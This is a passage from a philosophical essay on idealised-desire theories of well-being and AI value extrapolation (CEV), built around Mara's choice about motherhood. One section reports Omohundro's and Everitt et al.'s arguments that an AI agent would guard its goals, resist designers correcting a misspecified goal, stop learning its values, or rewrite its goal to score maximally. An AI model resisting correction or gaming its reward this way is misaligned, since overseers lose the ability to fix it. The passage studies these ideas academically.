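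She made the related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with their current motivations, and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to become. Gerald Beaulieu answers in his 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are themselves among those motivations. If Mara already hopes to become warmer and less wrapped up in her work, a warmer advisor reflects something she already wants. CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" relies on the same thought. But this answer doesn't help if Mara has no such hope, and that is the case in which motherhood would transform her most.

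Rosati's other objection is that a single advisor could not appreciate all the lives. Norlin contrasts the choice between liquorice and peach ice cream, which leaves your tastes as they were, with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and one of resolute obtuseness. Each life takes a different sort of person to appreciate it fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

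Norlin thinks Rosati shows how puzzling such an advisor would be without proving one impossible, whereas Shemmer accepts the argument against the theory in its usual form. Both have a point. A good novelist can make the contentment of a devoted mother and that of a solitary scholar equally understandable, so one mind seems able to understand very different lives. But if you asked the novelist which life was better for Mara, she would have to answer from some set of values, and understanding both characters would not give her those values.

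Norlin suggests repairing the view by redefining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. This works well for choices that don't change the chooser, but it is unclear how it would work for Mara. If full information means everything she could know while childless, the advisor may still not know what having a child is like. If it includes what she could find out by having one, the advisor has become a mother, with a mother's values.

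### Two informed Maras

Mara could have two advisors instead of one who has lived every life. One is Mara as a parent, fully informed about the childless life, and the other is Mara without children, fully informed about parenthood. The parent would still choose her child despite knowing exactly which discoveries she missed, and the other Mara would still choose her research despite knowing exactly how much she would have loved the child. Both are fully informed versions of Mara, and neither has made a mistake.

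Alex Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that disagreement of this kind is normal. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her idealised selves include a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York and a green-technology banker in Brussels. They also include a violent eco-terrorist, because nothing in Greenie's desires rules that life out once she knows how meaningful she would find it. The eco-terrorist despises the comfortable conservationist, who is horrified by her. More information removes desires that rest on errors, but it also reveals lives that the person had never thought of and would turn out to love, so the number of serious candidates may grow.

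One might break the tie by favouring the idealised self most like the actual person. Horne replies that several may be equally close, depending on whether we count a person's values by number, strength or duration. And the reason for idealising was that the actual self is often mistaken, so it is odd to give an idealised self authority for resembling it. In choices like Mara's, the rule would also tend to favour staying the same, however good the alternative was, because she is childless now and the informed childless Mara will usually resemble her more.

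Horne also considers having the idealised selves vote by Borda count. Each self ranks the n options, giving n − 1 points to the best, n − 2 to the next, and so on, and the option with the most points wins. This would probably favour moderate options and so steer Greenie away from terrorism. Horne thinks that the technical problems can be solved, but that the actual person might be unmoved by the result, since the voters may have backed the winning option for incompatible reasons. Voting also suits Greenie's choice better than Mara's, because there is no moderate option between having a child and not having one.

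Horne's own solution is modelled on trusteeship. The actual person hypothetically surveys all their idealised selves and chooses one to trust, and they should do whatever that self would want, even if it overrules their present wishes. An obvious objection is that this hands the decision back to the flawed self whom idealising was meant to correct. Horne replies that the correction has already happened, since every remaining candidate is fully informed and coherent, so the actual person's preference may decide between them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also argues that the actual self must choose which idealisation to trust.

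Horne denies that people would always pick the self most like them. Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this was what she had always been looking for. The example shows that trusteeship allows for transformation, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to build a helper that acts on the results. Timing also matters because, as Horne points out, once a person has made a commitment, their idealised selves are versions of someone who has made it. If Mara has a child and then surveys her options again, all the candidates will be idealised mothers. Some may regret the decision, but none will be the informed Mara who never had a child.

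Shemmer considers the disagreement from the advisor's side. Your informed self might undergo a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and then want you to convert too, even though that would be unreasonable from your current standpoint. Railton's theory does not specify how an advisor should adjust such wishes to suit you. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to define what is good for someone. Shemmer proposes that the advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone you have good reason to trust. This would stop the informed mother from simply recommending her own tastes. But Shemmer finds that the remaining advice is too limited to match our ordinary idea of a person's good, and in Mara's case it may leave neither advisor with much to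 say.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on desire should idealise those desires. He compared idealising to checking a watch's batteries before trusting it, which makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if desires make things good, a theorist seems to have no reason to improve them first. If improving them helps us find out what is good, then it was apparently good already, and the desires only track it.

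Sobel replies that idealising tracks what the options would be like. Suppose a company wants to know which ice cream you like best. It can cleanse your palate between samples, vary their order and make sure you are equally hungry for each. We can tell that these steps help without knowing your favourite flavour in advance, because they ensure that your preference responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste you used beforehand. Similarly, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Information makes desires more truly about their objects, so a theorist who bases value on desire has a good reason to care about informed desires.

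This reply is convincing, but it also limits how much idealising a theorist can justify. It supports giving Mara an accurate picture of motherhood, so that any desire she forms is about motherhood as it really is, but it does not support changing what she cares about. The tasting procedure works because cleansing your palate doesn't change your tastes. If Mara could get an accurate picture only by acquiring a mother's values, as Paul and Rosati both give some reason to think, then Sobel's justification would not cover the case where the advisor was needed. Sobel still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being available, but he grants that serious objections to them remain, including his own.

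### Estimating a good without defining it

A value-extrapolation procedure can avoid part of this dispute, because its designers need not claim that its output is what makes something good for Mara. Yudkowsky offers CEV as a way for an AI to find out what people want, accurately enough to act well. Such an estimate can be slightly wrong, or leave some close comparisons open, and still be useful, whereas a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, including bizarre ones.

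Yudkowsky has given Sobel a similar answer. He thinks an AI should build a predictive model of how a person decides and work out consistent values from it. The resulting evaluator would judge Mara's possible lives from an abstract model of them, so it would not need to live them in sequence or forget anything in between. He has an ethical reason for keeping the model abstract, since simulating a life in full detail might create a person who really lived it. But he concedes that he has no good account of how something without conscious experiences could correctly value Mara's.

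He traces the "better off dead" verdict to people's habit of judging things against what they already have. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, and experimenters can exploit such comparisons to lead people into circular preferences. Any procedure that extracts consistent values must therefore replace these comparisons with evaluations of the outcomes themselves. An idealised Mara with values extracted this way would have no reason to see her present life as a terrible fall from her idealised level. This removes the contrast effect, but she might still rate the unenhanced life low, without comparing it to anything, because she cares mostly about mathematics that only an enhanced mind can follow.

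To handle disagreement among a person's idealised selves, Yudkowsky points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The procedure would model many versions of Mara, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. Yudkowsky thinks the only limit on their number is how many the hardware can model. No member has to experience every life, so the procedure doesn't need Rosati's chameleon, but a member who has lived only one life may misjudge the others. Trading might also produce options that a simple vote would miss. For example, the mothers might accept a later pregnancy to secure a child, and the researchers might accept the child in return for two protected days a week.

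Somebody still has to decide who sits in the parliament. Suppose that Mara has one chance in five of becoming a mother, and that seats go to her possible selves in proportion to their probability. The childless Maras then hold 80 per cent of the seats, and the system may advise her against having a child largely because she was unlikely to have one. If each side gets half the seats, they may deadlock unless the procedure also counts how strongly each side feels. It must then compare the feelings of two people who may not share a scale. These choices are just as arbitrary when the system is estimating Mara's good instead of defining it, because it still has to produce some answer before it can act.

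Rosati's worry about alienation also remains a practical problem. A system that takes no position on the nature of value could still give Mara advice that she didn't recognise as having anything to do with her. This matters most if the system acts for her instead of only advising.

An estimate also needs a fact to estimate. Enoch's watch example makes sense only because there is a correct time, and Fred's diamond is in one box or the other. But if two fully informed Maras disagree and neither is in error, it is hard to say what fact a procedure would be approximating when it sided with one of them.

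Yudkowsky proposes that the procedure should model how a person's current values judge their possible futures, and should not adopt the desires that each future would produce. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want his volition to count that predictable enthusiasm as a reason to give him the drug. The example is persuasive, but partly because of how the drug creates the desire, and a mother's love for her child need not arise that way. Like Isaacs's appeal to current preferences, the rule settles Mara's case only by giving authority to the values she has today, and full information was supposed to make that unnecessary. Those values can include concern for the woman she would become and for whether that woman's new desires are satisfied. Yudkowsky admits that he has only relocated the problem, since the procedure must now represent how much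 Mara cares about her future selves without letting those selves decide.

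## The view that the present self should keep authority

Mara could refuse to let any imagined version of herself make the decision. On this view, an extrapolation of her values counts only so far as she accepts it now. She might accept the result once someone explains it to her. Or she might accept the steps that lead to it, such as learning more and thinking for longer, and agree to stand by whatever comes out. Much of the difficulty with the view comes from cases where she accepts every step but still recoils from the result.

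One reason to hold this view is that approval after the event is easy to produce. A commenter on the forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagines people designing a utopia for dogs, in which the dogs become immortal and more intelligent and lose all interest in dominating one another. Real dogs want to lead the pack and gorge on raw meat, so they don't want this utopia, but the commenter expects that the altered dogs wouldn't complain. Another commenter replies that not complaining afterwards is different from willingly choosing. Mara could give the same reply to a prediction that she would be content as a mother.

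### How far a helper may act on an extrapolation

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. He reasons that people are bad at extrapolating and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky allows some exceptions, such as parents and their children.

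Both reasons concern failings of human helpers that an AI might not share, since it might predict well and have no urge to meddle. Yudkowsky therefore says that genies call for different precautions. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway because Fred tells it to stop talking back.

For CEV, he suggested that distant selves should have more power to warn than to direct, so distance, spread and muddle should weaken an extrapolated "do this" much faster than an extrapolated "don't do that". If there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

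The rule works well when a warning excludes one option and leaves many others open. Mara has only two options, so a warning against childlessness would amount to an instruction to have a child. The rule would help her more if she were considering sterilisation. A distant self who warned her against that would keep both parenthood and childlessness open, and present Mara would still decide between them.

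In the same essay, Yudkowsky stopped treating these rules as a fixed part of the initial procedure and came to see them as rules for a pleasant world that humanity might choose to live in. He changed his view because a demand for wide agreement could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct. He also says that a person's immediate decision counts in the extrapolation, but that a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it, even though that self is more distant. The present self therefore has a strong say in CEV but not final authority. Yudkowsky adds that if CEV did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind, because he needs to make his own decisions in order to grow up.

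A commenter on another forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, proposes a stricter rule. An AI would act for people only where their current wishes and their extrapolated wishes agree, and it could not alter either unless they asked. The commenter argues that people probably couldn't tell whether the AI had extrapolated their wishes correctly, so their current wishes would serve as a check. If present Mara wanted to stay childless and extrapolated Mara wanted a child, the AI would help neither. In practice, present Mara would get her way, since staying childless requires no help.

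### Why an idealised self needs permission

These rules limit what others may do with an extrapolation. Mara could still wonder whether she should follow her idealised self when the two disagree. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that an idealised self has only as much authority as the actual person chooses to give it.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious that Carlsmith cannot see, or he may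 have become so alien that he is Carlsmith only in name.

If people were like a simple AI whose goal is written in a known place, someone could check whether galaxy Joe still had the original goal. But Carlsmith thinks human values are a tangle, and on the theories he is criticising, a person's values are whatever the right idealisation produces, so something has to determine which idealisation is right.

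Facts about the world can't determine on their own which imagined selves a person should listen to. Full information doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between a person's desires, and any further requirement, such as a vivid imagination or a cool head, is already a value judgement. Asking the idealised self to confirm the procedure is too easy a test. If somebody brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, the new you would probably endorse the brainwashing. So the actual person has to decide. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject both that self and the process that produced it.

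Carlsmith's argument depends on the premise that there are no independent truths about value for an idealised self to discover. Someone who believes in such truths could treat a better-informed self as an expert, whose authority doesn't depend on anyone's permission. Without that belief, it is hard to avoid Carlsmith's conclusion, at least as an objection to theories that treat the idealised self's verdict as automatically binding.

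But Carlsmith describes several problems with giving authority to the actual self. People may be as torn about which idealisation to trust as they are about the original choice. Mara might hope to become warmer and also suspect that this hope comes from her mother. It is unclear why a desire about one's desires should override an ordinary desire, since both are only desires. And if Mara's present opinion about idealisation were final, she could never be mistaken about it, although people plainly can be. For example, someone might gladly agree to look at a whirling pattern that would take over their mind.

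Carlsmith concludes that some choices of this kind create a person's values rather than discover them. This conclusion seems honest, but it gives little guidance to an AI that has to act before Mara has decided.

He still values idealised selves as advisors. He often imagines a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices would turn out, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because it is ordinary. If the ghost built civilisations and galaxy-sized brains, he would at first be strongly inclined to defer to it, but would become less confident as it grew harder to understand. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea that distance weakens an extrapolated wish. By the same reasoning, Mara might trust a version of herself who had seen more of life over one whose enhanced thinking she couldn't follow.

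### Why an agent would keep its goals

Steve Omohundro made a similar argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), claiming that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now wants. The change would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal, so the agent has a reason to guard against it.

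Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each step a score u between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies them by powers of a number γ between 0 and 1. The value of a future is

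u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ² × u(step 3) + …

This total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The result depends on which utility function assigns the scores and on whether the agent foresees how changing itself would change its behaviour.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives everything a score of 1, which guarantees it the maximum total of 10 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its goal this way, so it no longer needs to play good chess.

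An "ignorant" agent evaluates the future with its present utility function, but assumes that modifying itself will not change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts what its altered self would do. The chess-playing agent would see that a future self who was satisfied with any move would win fewer games, so it would keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its utility function does not depend on the modifications.

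A procedure that ranked Mara's options only by how much the resulting Mara approved of them would work like the hedonistic agent. It would rank a drug that made her content with anything above both motherhood and research. This is a good reason not to make later endorsement the only test.

The proof doesn't show that Mara should simply keep the values she has. Its agents care which utility function they have only because of what it will lead them to do, whereas people often want to value things differently for its own sake. Fred, for example, wants to stop hating. Omohundro makes an exception for a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for having a stored utility function equal to zero. He calls this kind of function very obscure, but it is ordinary for people to want to want something else. His other exceptions are an agent that deletes part of a bulky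 utility function to save storage, and one that gives itself a taste for revenge and shows this to its enemies to deter them.

Keeping one's goals also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal, and that if it was meant to learn its values gradually, through changes to its utility function, it would want to modify itself to stop learning. A person who treated her present values as final would likewise have reason to avoid any book or friend that might change them. The view is therefore plausible for people only if their present values can include doubts about those values.

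### Gandhi and the pills

It seems Mara could let her values develop without giving up authority, as long as she agreed to each change when it came. The blogger Scott Alexander shows what can go wrong with this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*.

Gandhi, a pacifist, would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer. But suppose the pill made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could use the money to save lives, so he takes the pill. Then he gets the same offer again. He might be willing to take five pills in all, but by the sixth offer, the Gandhi making the decision has 95 per cent of his original reluctance and cares slightly less about pacifism.

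Suppose Gandhi is offered a series of pills that each lower his reluctance to murder by 1 point, and at every stage he is comfortable with becoming up to 5 points more murderous than he is at that point. If his reluctance starts at 100, he accepts 99, the Gandhi at 99 accepts 98, and so on until he is killing people. Each Gandhi fully consents to the pill he takes, but the Gandhi at 100 would have refused to become the Gandhi at 94, let alone the one at 0. Consent to each step doesn't add up to consent to the whole series, because each pill also changes the person who decides about the next one.

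Gandhi's mistake is similar to the ignorant agent's, since he judges the first pill as though he would keep deciding by his original standards. A realistic Gandhi would foresee the whole series and refuse the first pill, unless he could find a way to stop himself later. Alexander finds it odd to refuse what is almost a free million dollars, so he suggests a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary limit that a person commits to defending. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

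The fence works, but it creates a problem for anyone who gives authority to the present self. When the sixth pill arrives, the Gandhi at 95 is the present self, and he would like to move the fence to 90. If the present self has authority, he may move it, and his values will keep changing. If the original Gandhi may bind him, then a past self is overruling a present one, and the past self's authority must rest on something other than being present. Mara could face the same problem if she took her enhancement in yearly doses and each dose slightly changed what she cared about, though whether enhancement does this is an empirical question.

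Extrapolation procedures often rely on stepwise consent as well. Yudkowsky says he would let people's medium-distance volitions decide whether an AI should act on their long-distance ones. He could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter recommends idealising in "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next", and Carlsmith agrees that this is a reasonable process to defer to. The commenter adds that a few steps may remove the most obvious problems, such as having to think while fending off catastrophe, but hard questions about which idealisation is best will remain. Even an early step may change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. If the first imagined improvement made Mara calmer, for example, it might strengthen her love of quiet evenings at the expense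 of her curiosity, and every later step would build on that change.

An obvious remedy is to let the present self inspect the end of the series as well as each step. Gandhi would then have stopped in time. But Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who could only approve or reject the extrapolated outcome. Even this judge would probably be horrified by something in a future that was in fact better.

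### Which changes of values are legitimate

Gandhi's pills and the changes that followed abolition could both win approval at every step and still lead to values that would appal the person at the start. If one series is corruption and the other is progress, the difference must lie partly in how each change comes about. Gandhi takes the pills for the money and accepts the loss of his pacifism in exchange. Many people who gave up racial prejudice did so because they came to think it was mistaken.

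The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann has tried to make this kind of distinction central to AI alignment. In the essays of *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are problematic, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, makes the same argument. By this standard, an AI would fail if it manipulated Mara or if it protected her present values from every influence.

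Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. Likewise, the legitimacy of a change in values would depend on how it came about. Ammann's preliminary account appeals to self-determination, which rules out brainwashing. But one reader raised the case of someone who expects to change and signs a legal agreement restricting their future self. The future self objects, although the same person knowingly arranged it. This is an everyday version of Gandhi's oath. Ammann concedes that self-determination alone doesn't settle everything.

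Carlsmith discusses a more specific test, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message, that counts against it. A hypnotic pattern that could convince you of anything fails, while a good argument passes because it would not have worked for the opposite conclusion. But the test also casts doubt on attachments that few people regard as the result of manipulation. People would have become attached to a different home town or family if they had grown up in it, and a mother would probably have loved whichever baby she had.

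Other influences pass Shulman's test and are still suspect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too thinks of it as brainwashing, though after reading it he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. The novel passes the test because it changes readers through what it says.

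In the discussion of *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a commenter suggests two tests that an extrapolation could use to discard an addict's desire for heroin. One is whether the person before the addiction would have wanted the desire removed. The other is whether the person without the desire, but otherwise much the same, would agree in retrospect that losing it was good. Neither test consults the addict, whose craving makes them want to keep it. The commenter admits that the line between heroin and, say, sex isn't sharp.

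The test gives a less clear answer for a mother's love. Even Mara as she is now would probably be appalled at the idea of removing a mother's love for her child. Yet a mother who had lost that love might be relieved to have more free time. The test also concerns removing a desire that somebody already has, whereas Mara is deciding whether to acquire one.

All of these tests compare one person before and after a change. Many changes can't be divided that way, because they spread through a society along with a new technology. Philip Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (2025) takes up Nicholas Rescher's older account, in which a society can acquire or abandon values, or the distribution of a value among its members can change. If an AI system used by millions of people slowly made independence less important to everyone, nobody would have had an occasion to refuse,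 so individual consent, even in its stepwise form, would offer little protection.

### Whether the view freezes people as they are

People can have a reason to become better even if only their present values count, because those values can include a wish to change. Fred hates Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that hope is as much a part of present Fred as the hatred is. A helper who respected Fred's present values would therefore help him to change. Yudkowsky suspects that if self-modification were routine, we would treat Fred's predictable regret after modifying himself like his predictable regret over the boxes.

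The answer depends on Fred already wanting the change. After a hundred pills, Gandhi might predictably regret his years of pacifism, but nobody thinks this gives the original Gandhi a reason to start taking them. Predictable regret matters in Fred's case because it comes from a self he hopes to become.

Any such hope of Mara's could also count in favour of having a child. She might also aspire to a kind of love she only half understands, and then it is harder to say whether her present self has accepted the result. But if she has no wish to change, then on this view even knowing for certain that she would be glad of her child for forty years would give her no reason to have one, unless she already cared whether her later self was glad.

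## The view that present and later selves should be weighed together

The previous two views each let a single Mara decide, either the idealised one or the present one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes to treat a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group, so every self has a say.

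He first rejects three simpler rules. The first is to choose whatever will best satisfy what your future selves will want, which gives too little weight to what you want now. The second lets people's wishes about their own values overrule their ordinary wishes, which he thinks gives those wishes about values too much power. The third assumes that there is one objectively correct set of values, which he finds implausible.

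### The weighted sum

In Pettigrew's theory, the group uses the present self's beliefs but pools everyone's values. If you decide for a group, he reasons, nobody in it can complain that you relied on your best estimate of the facts, but they can complain if you considered only your own tastes. For a person with n selves, the value of an act A is the sum, over all the possible states of the world S, of

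p(S if A) × [α₁ × u₁(A and S) + α₂ × u₂(A and S) + … + αₙ × uₙ(A and S)]

Here p is the present self's probability, u₁ is the first self's utility for the outcome, and α₁ is the weight on that self. The weights in each state add to 1. A state also specifies how the person's values develop, so different states can contain different later selves. If the present self has all the weight, the formula becomes ordinary expected utility.

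Suppose present Mara rates having no child at 7 and having one at 4. The mother she would become rates having the child at 9. If Mara stays childless, her values don't change and she goes on rating that life at 7. To keep things simple, we ignore her past selves and assume she is certain of all this. With weight w on her present self and 1 − w on her later self, the scores are:

- having a child: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
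- staying childless: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Having a child scores higher than staying childless only if w is below 0.4. If the two selves count equally, having a child scores 6.5 and staying childless scores 7, even though Mara as a mother would rate her life higher than Mara without a child would rate hers.

Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from the group members' opinions than necessary. Suppose three friends rate a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group rating of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a bad compromise, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three friends' ratings. If we measure distance as we do in ordinary space, the weighted averages of the members' ratings are exactly the group ratings that can't be moved closer to every member's at once.

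### Rating a life while living it

In this sum, each self rates only the life it belongs to. Present Mara belongs to both possible lives, so both her ratings count, but the mother's opinion of childlessness is left out. The sum does not measure later endorsement, which depends on how the later self compares the two options. Pettigrew shows the difference with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love both lemon sorbet and dark chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, and then get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then get the ice cream. You would prefer the ice cream after either pill, so you would endorse your choice only on the second menu. The first is still obviously better, because you get something you love.

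He also uses the sum to explain why "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad argument. A woman has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and prefer having that child to having had the other. Her later selves would be equally content either way, so her present preference decides the matter, and she should wait.

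Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they don't. He concludes that what you prudently ought to do depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and not on how you would have felt about a life you never led.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, supports this by showing that two plausible principles conflict. The first is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. The second is that if you would prefer one life to another whichever of them you led, it is better for you. Suppose that Mara would rate childlessness at 0 and motherhood at −2 if she were childless, but would rate them at 8 and 6 if she were a mother. A positive rating means that she favours a life, and zero means that she is indifferent to it. She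 prefers childlessness in both cases, so by the second principle it is better for her. But she would favour motherhood while living it and would be indifferent to childlessness while living that, so by the first principle only motherhood is good for her, and childlessness can't be better. Bykvist gives up the second principle.

His argument assumes that a person holds the same attitudes throughout each possible life, so it doesn't cover a present self who differs from the later one. If we extended it to Mara's original case by asking only how she would feel after the choice took effect, the comparison would be 9 against 7, and she should have the child. This is the same as setting w to zero. It seems reasonable if Mara wants to do research only as long as she enjoys it, but it is harder to accept if research is one of her ideals. As Bykvist himself observes, someone who wants to be honest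 wants to be honest even in a future where they no longer care about honesty.

### Whether two selves share a scale

Both ways of comparing Mara's lives assume that the mother's 9 and the childless Mara's 7 are on the same scale. The usual way to measure utilities is with gambles. If Mara puts the worst life she can think of at 0 and the best at 10, a 7 means that she would be indifferent between childlessness for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best life and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The mother's 9 comes from a gamble between the lives that she considers best and worst. A scale from 0 to 5 would describe her preferences equally well, and on that scale her rating is 4.5. Having a child then scores

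4w + 4.5(1 − w) = 4.5 − 0.5w

which is less than 7 whatever the weight. For every w below 0.4 the answer has flipped, although nothing about either Mara has changed.

Moving the zero point can also change the answer. In a group with fixed members, adding a constant to one member's ratings raises every option equally, so it doesn't change which option wins. But the mother exists only if Mara has the child, so lowering her ratings by 3 lowers only the score for having the child, to 6 − 2w, and that option loses again. The two selves' scales must therefore share both a unit and a zero point.

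Pettigrew considers several ways to align the two selves' scales of value. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy, so Mara would ask whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or the mother in another. If Paul is right, she can't know enough about the mother to answer. Another method sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But then someone could raise the value of lemon ice cream for himself just by imagining worse tortures. A third method relies on finding two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. This fails because a complete description of an outcome includes whether Mara has the child. As a mother, she would value every outcome with the child more than she does now, and every outcome without the child less.

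His own solution compares differences in ratings. Suppose the mother judges that her rating of having a child has risen by exactly the amount by which she used to prefer childlessness. That gap was 3 points, so on present Mara's scale the mother's rating is 4 + 3 = 7. Having a child would then score 7 − 3w, and would lose to childlessness unless present Mara had no weight. One such judgement is enough for Mara's two options, and a second would align the scales completely.

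This also partly answers Isaacs's objection that Mara can't tell what another parent's 12 would be on her own scale. A parent might report that their rating of parenthood rose by twice the gap they used to see between the two lives. This compares two differences on a single scale, so it means the same whatever units the parent uses. Mara would still have to assume that her own values would shift in the same proportion, and trust the parent's memory of how they used to feel.

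### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts very few limits on the weights. Even equal weights favour whichever values a person holds for longest. Suppose Mara is 35, expects to live to 85, and counts every year from the age of 20 equally. If a child would change her values at once, 15 of those 65 years belong to selves with her present values, so w is about 0.23. Having a child then scores about 7.8 and staying childless about 7. If she were considering adoption at 60, with the same ratings, w would be about 0.62 and she should stay childless.

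Pettigrew prefers to weight selves by how closely they are connected to the present one. He takes this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that merely being the same person often matters less than how much two selves have in common, such as shared memories, beliefs and experiences. Mara may therefore give less weight to her distant future selves.

Past selves are a harder case. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and describes a woman who spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. She has just lost interest in music and wants to take up a place to study physics, which she earned through that work. He argues that she should give some weight to the selves who made these sacrifices. But he counts something as a sacrifice only if the person would get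 no return even if everything went as they intended. On this view, Mara owes something to a younger self who studied hard only to keep her options open, but nothing to one who studied hard so that she could spend her life in research, because that was an investment. This seems wrong, since the younger self who wanted a life in research cared more about the life that having a child would disrupt.

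Shared values are another kind of connection, and Parfit's best-known example concerns a nineteenth-century Russian. In Pettigrew's version, a young socialist count will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. He signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies and that only his wife can cancel. Expecting to lose his ideals with age, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he does ask, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. People can normally release others from promises made to them, so if the older man cannot, he must in some important sense be a different person from the young man who received the promise.

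Pettigrew concludes that selves should get more weight the closer their values are to those of the present self. This gives the young count a reason to bind his later self, but it gives the older count an equally good reason to ignore the young one, whose values are just as far from his own. The example shows that a person's past ideals can bind other people, such as a wife who has made a promise, but it gives much less reason to think that they bind the person who has lost them.

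The rule also makes it harder for Mara to justify becoming a mother. If she gives the mother a weight below 0.6 because their values are so different, she stays childless, and she discounts the mother only because motherhood would change her. In his earlier paper on transformative experience, Pettigrew worried that such discounting was a kind of chauvinism about one's current values. A left-wing voter may be entitled to discount the right-wing self she might become, but Pettigrew thought something would have gone wrong if he decided against adopting only because a parent's values were far from his own.

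### Becoming easy to satisfy

The sum can also favor changing one's values to suit one's circumstances. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose that someone living under an oppressive government has one past, one present and one future self, all with equal weight. If she campaigns for reform, all three rate the result at 4. If she learns to love the government, her past and present selves rate the result at 2, but her future self rates it at 9. The averages are 4 and 4.33, so the view implies that she should learn to love the government. Pettigrew finds conclusions like this monstrous. Giving no weight to selves with immoral values could avoid some of them, but it would not help when someone sells out without adopting immoral values.

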